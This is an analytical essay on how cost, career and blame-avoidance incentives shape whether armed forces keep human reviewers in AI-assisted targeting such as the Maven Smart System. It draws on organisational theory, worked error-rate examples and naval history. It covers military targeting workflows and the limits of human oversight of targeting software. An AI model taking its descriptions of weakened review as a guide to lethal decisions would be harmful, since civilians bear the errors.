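# Why armed forces keep or remove humans in AI-assisted targeting: costs, careers and institutional interests

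## Who does what in AI-assisted targeting

Targeting is how armed forces find, check, approve and assign the people or things they are going to attack. Much of it is office work. Analysts study video and intercepted calls, officers keep lists of targets, lawyers advise, and a commander approves. Over the past decade, the United States, Israel and other countries have moved parts of this work to software that can find targets, rank them and assign them to units. They have therefore had to decide how many people to keep in the process and what authority to give them. Speed, accuracy, law and ethics affect that decision. So do three institutional incentives: the cost of personnel, specialists' interest in keeping their careers, and organisations' interest in surviving and avoiding blame.

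The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes its history and functions. Google worked on the project first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over and has been the main contractor since. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran, and in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary wrote that it would become a formal programme in the Pentagon's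 budget.

### One target, six steps

Suppose a drone films a truck with a rocket launcher on its bed, parked beside a row of houses. To destroy the truck, people or software have to identify it, locate it, establish that an attack would be lawful, decide how urgent the attack is, assign it to a unit, and fire. Staffs divide and name these steps differently, but the work is much the same.

Identification used to begin with an analyst watching a screen. In Iraq and Afghanistan the American military had more cameras than trained people to watch them, and some of the footage went unreviewed. Maven's computer-vision models now do the first pass and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Imagery analysts then check the label. When the evidence is a phone call, language analysts translate it and judge what the speaker meant. A former chief technology officer of the programme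 told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven's large language models can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time.

After the software marks a launcher on a video frame, analysts and targeting officers still have to determine its position, compare that with what other sensors show, and track the launcher if it moves before a weapon can hit it. Most of the work the software saves at this stage is clerical. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such tools his colleagues spent about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it.

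Then there are the houses. International humanitarian law obliges an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises it. A targeting officer assembles the case that the truck is a military object. Civilian-harm specialists estimate who is in the houses and what a given bomb would do to them. A military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be legal, and the commander decides. Maven can show where civilians and friendly forces are, but Palantir's list of its baseline capabilities, which CSIS reproduces, contains no legal review. (Palantir does not present the list as complete.)

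On a busy day, a headquarters has more nominations (proposed targets not yet approved) than aircraft. Targeting officers rank these targets according to the commander's objectives. Software can help with the ranking, and language models can suggest courses of action, but someone has to set their priorities.

Maven's recommendations go furthest in assignment, where its algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that getting from a detection to an attack used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving the detections by hand from one to the next. The user can now order the strike from the same screen. Weapon operators, such as the crew who fly a remotely piloted aircraft from the ground, carry out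 the order, and the headquarters watches the result.

The software is used most for identifying, locating and assigning targets. Most of the reviewers, who check nominations before an attack, work between those steps, so faster work in the earlier steps gives them more to check. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this. It reports that an exercise cell of about 20 people matched one of more than 2,000, but that figure measures staff and output.

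### Decision support, autonomous weapons and "the loop"

As CSIS describes it, Maven is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets and leaves approval to a person. An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* gives the Red Cross definition, in which the weapon's sensors detect characteristics such as heat, shape or speed and the weapon compares them with a stored target profile. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

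Automated targeting does not require modern AI. In a 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement, points out that the Phalanx shipboard gun, the Aegis naval combat system and the Patriot air-defence system have been able to select and engage targets for decades using rules that programmers wrote by hand.

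The boundary between human and software roles is less clear in the field than on paper. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a *New York Times* investigation described by Outlook India, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and software on board then selected the specific object to hit, probably the propane tanks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that targeting software should count as a weapon system because it fuses the sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, systems like Maven could come under rules that now apply to weapons.

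Soldiers and officials usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each attack, on the loop if a person can only watch the system and stop it, and out of the loop if nobody is involved once the system is running. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) wants the Pentagon to drop this vocabulary. His first complaint is that whether someone is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control can correctly be described as in the loop of driving the car, since she steers, or as on the loop of keeping her distance from the car ahead.

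The Army's C-RAM is a gun that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, usually with very little time before the gun fires. A former operator said that pressing the button in that time starts to reach the limits of human reaction. He was in the loop by the definition, though some critics would say he wasn't.

DiNapoli also writes that the loop appears nowhere in Pentagon policy, but it now appears in Pentagon doctrine, the official guidance on how forces operate. The Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Bloomberg's journalists read the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their report. The new doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates actions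 and people monitor them, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It also states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was talking about the present and the doctrine's passage on autonomous systems is about the future.

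### Three things "keeping a human" can mean

Keeping a human in targeting can mean keeping a post, time for review or the power to refuse, and much of the confusion comes from treating these as one thing. An armed force keeps the post if its staff chart still includes an analyst or a lawyer. It keeps time for review if whoever holds the post is able to look at the evidence, and it keeps the power to refuse if a reviewer's "no" stops the attack.

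Posts, time and power can easily exist without one another. The C-RAM operator has a post and some formal power, but almost no time. A lawyer whose commander may overrule her can have a post and plenty of time, but no power to refuse. An army could also cut nine out of ten reviewers and give the remaining one a veto, which would eliminate most of the posts but might increase human power. When an official says that humans remain in the loop, it is unclear whether he means posts, time or power unless he specifies.

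The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, quoted by DiNapoli, list nine roles that a human can play in an automated process. They include desirable ones, such as correcting errors, but also slowing the process down, carrying the liability, and serving as a "warm body" whose presence preserves a job. DiNapoli argues that "human in the loop" cannot work as a standard because it covers all nine. He would replace it with "meaningful human control" over the whole system, including its design and testing.

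ARI proposes a law requiring a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. Five seconds might be enough to stop an attack that is obviously wrong, but it is not enough to read an intelligence file.

Even a reviewer with an assigned role, enough time and the authority to intervene can follow a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). ARI expects automation bias and short decision windows to reduce on-the-loop supervision to rubber-stamping.

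### The rules that limit the choice

The central American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and covers autonomy in weapon systems. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never had a clear definition. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system and called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive instead imposes procedures, namely testing and an extra review for weapons above a certain level of autonomy. According to Lawfare, a national security law website, some leaders in the department saw that review as a bureaucratic barricade against building autonomous systems at all. The directive covers weapons, and DiNapoli sees a regulatory gap in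 the earlier use of AI to develop targets.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted. It is not clear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it, so a new version may already be in force.

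Congress may go further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises. The draft repeats the "appropriate levels" phrase and adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. AI could have no part in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon proposes to cut by two-thirds. The draft protects the power to stop a system, but the summary mentions no minimum number of staff and no minimum time to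 decide.

Suppliers can also try to set limits. Anthropic, whose Claude models had provided Maven's language functions, refused in 2026 to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

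In November 2026, the UN review conference on conventional weapons gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons but no mandate for a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

All of these rules, existing and proposed, leave armed forces a lot of discretion, and institutional incentives can affect how they use it.

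### The three incentives

The simplest institutional interest is in reducing personnel costs by doing the same work with fewer or lower-paid people, which usually favours removing humans. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, Navy investigators acknowledged that designers tend to add automation for economic reasons, such as smaller crews, without considering the effect on operators. But cost can also favour keeping someone who is expensive to replace. A programme manager who leaves a person to approve each shot may avoid the extra review under Directive 3000.09 and the staff hours and delay it involves.

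Specialists have careers at stake. A career field is a recognised military specialty with its own training, posts and promotions, and its members lose if the work disappears. Imagery analysts who insist that a person check every label are protecting their posts, whether or not the checks catch anything. The checks may well catch something, so the analysts' motives are hard to read. People whose careers depend on the machines push the other way. The Army issued guidance in October 2026 that expands its career fields in unmanned systems and robotics, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Officers in those fields will do better the more autonomous systems the Army buys.

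Organisational self-preservation is an organisation's interest in keeping its mission, budget, autonomy and reputation, including by avoiding blame. It can favour keeping humans because a person at the controls is somebody to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The collision of the USS John S. McCain killed ten sailors. The Navy's first investigation mainly blamed complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedure, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. ProPublica journalists found no known consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed that system. An operator who approves AI nominations is in a similar position, although the McCain case did not involve targeting.

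An organisation whose mission is autonomy has a self-interested reason to reduce the role of humans. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered a pathway to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, and the Senate committee's draft would authorise a similar command with its own budget line. Such a command would have reason to find more work for autonomous systems, though it might also be right that they are needed. ARI, which wants more human control, concedes that jamming is the strongest operational case for removing the human, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator must either carry on alone or stop being useful. Officers would make the same request to Congress whether they wanted to protect the command's budget or were worried about jamming.

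## What theories of organisations predict

Because different motives can lead to the same request, it helps to work out beforehand what each incentive would produce. Most of the theories economists and political scientists have about costs, careers and self-preservation are older than AI-assisted targeting, so applying them here takes some extrapolation.

### Costs: cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

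A headquarters can use analysts or software to identify trucks. If software gets cheaper and wages don't, a manager who wants to keep down the cost of identifications will use more software and less analyst time on each one, which economists call substitution. The number of analysts could still rise, because a commander may want more identifications once they are cheap. If the commander still wants 1,000 a day, some analysts will lose their posts, but if he now wants 5,000, and each still takes a few minutes of somebody's time, the headquarters could need more people than before.

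Automation can also fail to save money. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, give the example of shops that installed self-checkout machines to save on cashiers' wages, then lost those savings to maintenance, upgrades, theft and annoyed customers. These losses at least appeared in the shops' own accounts, so the shops could see that the idea had failed.

An armed force that saves money on reviewers may not bear the consequences of the resulting errors. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, points out that the consequences of error in military AI fall largely on taxpayers and on civilians near the target, while secrecy keeps outsiders from measuring performance. Civilians can also be harmed without any error, because the law permits some incidental harm in attacks on lawful targets. Commanders assess proportionality one attack at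 a time, so if software finds five times as many lawful targets, total civilian deaths can rise steeply without any single attack breaking the law.

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubt that software will replace people in war on a large scale. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the object on a truck is a launcher, and judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. They expect easier prediction to increase the demand for people who can decide what the predictions are for, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

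Let p be the probability that the truck carries a launcher, V the value of destroying it if it does, and C the harm done by attacking if it doesn't. Attacking is better than holding fire when pV > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(V + C). If a mistaken attack is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the commander should be more than 90 per cent sure before attacking. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. Software can estimate p, but someone has to supply V and C, and the houses beside the truck make C hard to settle in advance.

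Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use a similar model, in which the payoff of a risky action depends on the facts and the payoff of a safe action doesn't. Working out the payoffs, which they call judgment, takes effort. They find that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. That condition may not hold in war. If nobody can work out what an outcome is worth, a better estimate of its probability may not make anyone try harder to do so.

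Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data is available and how difficult the judgment is. Logistics has plenty of data and clear goals, and they expect machines to take over much of it. Strategy has sparse data and hard judgments, so it stays with people. Intelligence work combines plentiful data with hard judgments, and there they want software to advise and people to decide. They label the combination of a clear goal and poor data "automation risk", and their example is targeting error. A machine instructed to destroy launchers will keep attacking even when its data is too poor to distinguish a launcher from a water tank.

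History also supports their argument. Guided weapons let air forces attack with fewer bombs, but choosing where to aim them took larger headquarters and better-educated staff. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), their later article in *International Security*, concludes that heavier reliance on AI will make people more important in war, because good data and clear judgment are harder to get there than in business.

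Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes human judgment more important to the work, but an armed force may not pay for more people to exercise it, especially if those who suffer from bad judgment are outside the organisation. They also describe a way to use less of it. If a commander can specify in advance exactly when to attack, one judgment covers thousands of cases, and authority moves to the top. They think this is rarely possible in combat, but a force that wants to spend less on staff has a reason to believe it often is.

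A general rise in the demand for judgment would not protect the people now doing the job either. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect forces to need "technically savvy" personnel who can reconfigure software in the field, but an imagery analyst who loses her post does not benefit when the force hires a data engineer. The 2020 essay treats AI as a tool for prediction, but language models now propose courses of action. A commander who accepts a model's ranking of those courses has let the software supply some of V and C, even if he doesn't realise it.

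### Careers: whose work the organisation values

The standard account of what military organisations protect is *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) by Morton Halperin, a political scientist who had served in the Pentagon. Halperin used "organizational essence" to mean the dominant group's view of what missions and capabilities the organisation should have. Officials fight to gain and keep the money and missions that belong to this essence. They care much less about everything else, although they may take on a marginal job to stop a rival from getting it.

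Pilots have long been the dominant group in the US Air Force. Halperin's theory suggests that such a service will defend jobs flying aircraft more strongly than jobs checking target lists. The Air Force's treatment of Predator pilots is a test of this. If the theory is right, career interests would affect which humans stay more than how many. Civilian-harm specialists are badly placed to keep their jobs, since no service sees their work as part of its identity and much of that work involves asking the dominant group to delay.

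Barrett-Taylor and Wilde describe the Human Terrain Teams that the United States and its allies sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to collect knowledge of local culture for commanders. As remote surveillance and targeting came to lead the campaigns, commanders arguably set the teams' work aside because it didn't fit the established way of handling information. This matches Halperin's account of what happens to marginal functions. But the teams' reports may also have been less useful than drone video, and this case alone can't rule that out.

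The political scientist Stephen Rosen focused more on how such organisations manage to change. He argued that they find this difficult because "they are designed not to change," a line quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation*. In his account in *Winning the Next War* (1991), peacetime innovation begins when senior officers see that the security environment has changed and form a new theory of how to win. The theory implies new tasks, and the service creates a promotion path for the people who perform them. Without that path, young officers who learn the new way of fighting never reach the ranks where they could defend it.

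Rosen's best-known example is naval aviation, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) retells. William Moffett, the first head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, was a battleship officer, and the aviators at first objected to him. The new ideas about carriers could not have succeeded without a political fight inside the officer corps, and Moffett proved good at it. The change took 24 years, from the first formal consideration of naval aviation in 1919 to a settled carrier doctrine in 1943.

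If targeting software follows the same course, officers who built their careers on it will take a couple of decades to reach the top of the services. The Army's new robotics career fields would be an early step along the path Rosen describes. Until people from those fields sit on promotion boards, we should expect officers from older specialties to adopt the software where it helps them and otherwise defend their own posts.

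Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) describes a faster route to change. Posen, also a political scientist, argued that armed forces left to themselves seek size, wealth and autonomy and avoid disruptive change. In his account, civilian leaders intervene when they feel threatened from abroad, and they often rely on unconventional officers for inside knowledge of the profession. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* describes Posen's theory as top-down and driven by civilian leaders, and Rosen's as bottom-up and driven by competition within a service.

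The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Sullivan describes, is close to Posen's pattern. It says that "speed wins", and exercises that fail to "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a review of their resources. This gives officers a budgetary reason to use AI even if doing so will not get anyone in their specialty promoted. On Posen's account, the number of humans in targeting should fall soon after an order like this. Rosen's account suggests that units will comply on paper and that lasting change will not come until the promotion system supports it, though both accounts could be right about different years.

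### Self-preservation: capacity and blame

An organisation that wants to change may not be able to. Michael Horowitz, the official who later handled the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, studied this problem as an academic in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to adopt it. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both. He gauges a force's ability to change by how broadly it defines its main task, how much it experiments and how old it is, and old organisations with a narrow idea of their task do worst.

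Targeting software is cheap compared with a carrier, but reorganising a headquarters around it is harder than buying it, because someone must decide whose approval is no longer needed. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that many forces will install the software without changing their staff structure. An observer could easily mistake this for specialists protecting their careers, when the organisation actually lacks the know-how to work without them. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that successful commercial AI depends on favourable institutional conditions that war may not offer. A force that copies a company's staffing without having the company's data might also cut the people who had been making up for bad data.

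Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone" explains why an organisation might keep a human operator who has limited control over a system. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the operator, as the person nearest to the accident, can take the blame for a failure in the same way, which protects the technology's reputation.

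One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. The public learned only later about the control-room design and about managers who had put off repairs.

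Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Elish notes that under the American certification standards she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. ARI's proposed minimum of five seconds for a human decision could have the same effect in targeting. A system that gave the operator five seconds would comply, and any bad attack would count as the operator's mistake.

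Operators do not always get the blame for accidents. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Lawyers and newspapers blamed the machine. Elish gives two reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. The technicians also had no sign of trouble except patients' complaints of pain, whereas the crews at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 knew something was wrong. Blame therefore tends to fall on the operator when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator appears to have had a chance to stop it. A reviewer who signed an approval form before a widely reported attack meets both conditions.

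Elish's cases are civilian, and she says that a crumple zone can arise by accident. The claim that armed forces keep reviewers to have somebody to blame goes further than hers. It would need evidence about intentions, or at least a pattern in which armed forces keep the reviewers but give them less time to review targets and less power to refuse them.

The wish to avoid blame can also give officials a reason to remove human reviewers. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde borrow the economist Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for a technology or process onto which people offload responsibility. If officials can say that the software chose the target, they don't need an operator to take the blame, so they lose less by removing the reviewer. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe a middle case, in which "everyone is responsible, and no one is" because judgment is spread so widely across an organisation.

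### Twenty reviewers: an illustrative example

In a hypothetical headquarters, twenty reviewers each work eight hours a day, a total of 9,600 minutes. New software raises the number of nominations from 1,000 to 5,000 a day, but the number of reviewers stays the same. Assume that 10 per cent of nominations are wrong both before and after the change, and that with less time for each one, the reviewers catch 20 per cent of the wrong nominations instead of 60 per cent.

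| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations per day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Minutes for each | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong nominations caught | 60 | 100 |
| Wrong nominations that pass | 40 | 400 |

Ten times as many wrong nominations pass, 400 in total. If the reviewers had still caught 60 per cent, 200 would have passed, so half of the 400 comes from the higher volume and half from rushed review. The headquarters would need 100 reviewers, 80 more than it has, to restore 9.6 minutes for each nomination. It would have to pay the extra reviewers from its personnel budget, while the errors don't appear in any budget.

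A manager could conclude from the same numbers that things were going well, because each reviewer now catches five wrong nominations a day instead of three. The headquarters also approves 4,500 correct nominations instead of 900 (if reviewers reject none of the correct ones), which is a real military gain. A commander might accept the 400 errors because he wants the targets, not because he wants to save on payroll, and the staffing would look the same in either case.

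The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If the new software were also more accurate, so that only 2 per cent of its nominations were wrong, 80 wrong nominations would pass review instead of 400, even with hurried reviewers. Judging whether a headquarters has saved money but lost accuracy therefore requires the software's error rate and the share of errors the staff catch, not just the number of reviewers.

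In the reverse case, the software is very good, and only 20 of its 1,000 nominations are wrong. The reviewers catch 10 of those, but because they distrust the software, they also reject 49 of the 980 correct ones. Their review raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 59 and lowers accuracy from 98 per cent to about 94 per cent.

The reviewers prevented ten wrongful approvals but caused 49 missed targets, so they are still worth having if a wrongful attack is more than about five times as bad as a missed target. But if they also reinstate 15 items that the software had rightly screened out, there are 25 wrongful approvals instead of the 20 there would be without reviewers, as well as the 49 missed targets. The reviewers then increase both kinds of error, so they are not useful however the two are weighed. Their posts could still survive, because their career field may have written the rule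 that requires a signature, or their commander may like to have someone else's name on the file.

### Where bias enters

The example starts with nominations arriving on a reviewer's screen. By then, institutional incentives have already had two chances to affect the result.

Institutional interests can first affect which system an armed force buys and how it tests that system. A unit that risks losing resources for using too little AI has a reason to prefer a system it can field quickly, and an office that has championed a product has a reason to want it to pass its tests. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, describes a subtler problem. Developers test these systems with trained operators, and if the combination performs badly, they often change the display or the training until operators accept the machine's correct answers.

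Davidovic imagines testers who keep rejecting a correctly identified target because something beside it looks like a school bus but isn't one. When the developers remove the distracting information from the display, the testers agree with the software more often and the measured accuracy rises. This is a reasonable fix for the test, but in the field the object may one day be a real school bus, and the display will omit the information that would have made the operator hesitate. This can happen even if nobody involved is careless or self-interested, though a deadline would make it more likely.

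The next opportunity comes when someone sets thresholds and staffing. Targeting software typically scores each detection, and someone decides what score makes it a nomination. Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, points out that no setting can eliminate both missed threats and unintended harm. A lower threshold misses fewer launchers but produces more false alarms and gives reviewers more work. If an operations staff sets the threshold and a personnel office sets the number of reviewers, the figure of 1.9 minutes results from their two decisions, though neither chose it.

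Overloaded staff may also change the system's settings. Hill and Gerras, who have both taught at the US Army War College, expect decision-makers with a growing backlog to lower the priority of some decisions, extend deadlines, show less information on screen or let the software handle more cases alone. Each change eases the workload of the person who makes it but passes a problem to someone else, while the staff chart still lists a human in the loop.

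Finally, Hill and Gerras predict that reviewers with too little time to judge each nomination will bundle many recommendations into one approval or defer to the software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) study the general tendencies, automation bias and algorithm aversion, in West Point cadets. People make similar mistakes without software. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification produced about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012, with confirmation bias a recurring problem. Hill and Gerras also mention an experiment in which people judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. If that effect carries over to targeting, reviewers might be less careful about a person nominated by a machine.

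Reviewers' own interests also matter. If a refusal requires a written explanation and an approval takes one click, tired reviewers will approve. If they have seen a colleague punished for a bad approval, they may refuse too often, a reasonable way to protect themselves that can look like distrust of algorithms. Training can correct reviewers' habits, but it won't change the threshold or the display.

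### The case against human approval, and the reply

Santoro thinks that in combat, a human with enough time is not always an improvement. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers have to decide whether the van in front of them is the threat, based on its movements, its timing and what is normal for the area. Santoro rejects the usual claim that such judgments can't be written into software. He argues that if the cues are regular enough to guide a human, a model can use them, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

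He responds similarly to the objection that every battle is new, arguing that a situation that confuses a model trained on extensive data will probably confuse a tired operator too. He would have people decide beforehand how much risk of each error to accept, build those limits into the system, and then monitor the whole system for drift. These steps would replace the approval of individual attacks as the main safeguard. He thinks designers, buyers and commanders can be held accountable for mistakes, negligence or intent much as soldiers are now.

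Hill and Gerras add that delay is itself harmful, because when hundreds of sensors and weapons depend on each other's timing, one late approval makes the next recommendation out of date. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between an operator who picks one target and an operator who defines an area and a target description, if their information is equally good. She asks what purpose the person serves if a system harms fewer civilians without someone approving each target.

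The best reply is that Santoro's argument assumes an operator who is under extreme time pressure and knows no more than the system. That assumption fits the crew of a C-RAM gun quite well. But a lawyer with an afternoon to examine a planned attack on a building, or an analyst who can telephone the unit that watched the van being loaded, can add information that the model never had.

Goldfarb and Lindsay add that an enemy who learns which cues the model uses will change vehicles, hide among civilians or feed the sensors false data. The model may then apply a trade-off that its designers settled before the war to a situation they didn't foresee. Santoro is right that a human may also be fooled, but a thousand copies of the same rule will all fail in the same way, while a mixed group of people might notice the deception at different times.

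His proposal to monitor the system as a whole also needs more reviewers than it appears to. To detect that a model has started to misidentify vans, people with time and access to other evidence must carefully check at least a sample of its nominations. Sullivan notes that classification and legal doctrines such as the state secrets privilege shield military technology from outside examination. Even if engineers and procurement officers are formally responsible, the operator may still be the only one held to account, as Elish would expect.

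Santoro and his critics could agree on much of this. Human approval adds little when the reviewer has only seconds and no independent information, and keeping it in those cases may do harm. It helps most when the attack can wait and the reviewer has information the software lacks. The illustrative example can support either side, depending on the minutes and error rates used. An armed force could test whether approval improves a particular system by comparing errors with and without reviewers. Its willingness to do so would be evidence about its motives.

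### Incentives and rival explanations

Speed, jamming, accuracy, law and ethics can each lead to the same staffing pattern as an institutional incentive, but each applies only in some situations, which helps to tell the explanations apart. The need for speed is a good reason to remove a person from the defence of a ship under missile attack, but a poor reason to remove one from planning next week's targets. Jamming doesn't explain why a headquarters with secure landlines would remove a lawyer.

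A force that cared mainly about accuracy would measure errors before and after changing its staffing, then keep or remove people according to the results. If law were the reason for keeping people, we would expect to find them at the points where a rule calls for human judgment, and their roles to change when the rule does. Ethical concern should lead a force to give reviewers time and the power to refuse, even where no rule demands it, because reviewers without them cannot protect the people in targeted houses.

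| Incentive | What we should observe if it is at work | Rival explanations that predict the same | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, removing humans | Reviewers' posts go, or nominations rise with no new staff | Speed, accuracy | Whether cuts also reach attacks that can wait, and whether anyone measured errors first |
| Cost, keeping humans | A person stays where full autonomy would bring extra testing, review or maintenance | Law, accuracy | Whether the person goes once the extra expense does |
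| Careers, keeping humans | The dominant specialty keeps its posts and marginal specialties lose theirs | Accuracy, law, ethics | How many errors each specialty catches |
| Careers, removing humans | Officers whose promotion depends on autonomous systems press for more of them | Speed, jammed communications | Whether they press as hard where there is time and the link is secure |
| Self-preservation, keeping humans | The post stays while time and the power to refuse shrink, and inquiries blame the operator | Law, ethics | Minutes per nomination, and how often a refusal stops an attack |
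| Self-preservation, removing humans | Units adopt AI to protect budgets, and officials attribute errors to the software | Speed, jammed communications, accuracy | Whether adoption slows when the budget threat ends |

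## What the record of military careers shows

Long before targeting software existed, armed forces had to decide what to do with specialists whose work a machine could take over. How they treated those specialists and the people who ran the new machines gives some idea of how much career interests affect such decisions. The evidence is hard to interpret because officers who defended their own work usually had military reasons too, some of them good.

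### Steamships, a drone helicopter and a carrier drone

Line officers controlled a sailing ship's movement by ordering men to work the sails. Steam gave control of propulsion to engineers below decks, whom line officers came to see as a threat, according to an essay on naval aviators for the U.S. Naval Institute. In 1869 a US Navy board controlled by line officers condemned the steamship Wampanoag and her class as "scarcely more than naval trash", although the ship had set a world speed record of 16 knots and handled easily in bad weather during sea trials.

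Nine years later, in a letter to the navy secretary, more than 300 line officers traced the trouble to the engineers' discontent with their "inevitable secondary importance". The board may also have worried about the price of coal or the reliability of engines, but the letter is unusually direct evidence of a career motive because the officers were complaining about rank. The Navy didn't start building its steel steam fleet until 1883, years behind other navies.

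In the 1960s the Navy put an uncrewed helicopter, the QH-50 or DASH (drone antisubmarine helicopter), on its destroyers to attack submarines at longer range. The Navy later adapted it for bombing, spotting gunfire, carrying cargo and gathering intelligence. Naval aviators wanted to fly fast jets and refused to be involved. Surface warfare officers, who run the ships, operated DASH instead as a side duty, often with little training and for only a few months at a time. Congress stopped funding it once crewed antisubmarine helicopters had improved. According to the Naval Institute essay, the program ended because neither group of officers wanted it.

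DASH had no career field, so few people had time to become good at operating it, and no admiral had built his career on it. It may also have been worse than the crewed helicopter. Without loss rates, or a comparison of how well the crewed and uncrewed helicopters hunted submarines, it is hard to say how much the officers' indifference mattered. The two explanations overlap, because poor training would have made DASH perform badly however good the machine was.

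The X-47B, an experimental jet built by Northrop Grumman, was much more capable. In 2013 it landed itself on an aircraft carrier, which is among the hardest things a naval aviator learns to do. The Navy planned to follow it with an operational drone that could spy and strike from carriers, under a programme called UCLASS, but then asked for a tanker instead, now the MQ-25 Stingray. The commentator in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Culture and Drones* is convinced that naval aviators were behind the change. He writes that they had watched drones take money and squadrons from the Air Force's fighters and didn't want a competitor to the naval version of the F-35. He cites no documents, and he had worked as a consultant on Boeing's design for the strike drone, so he had his own reasons to regret its loss.

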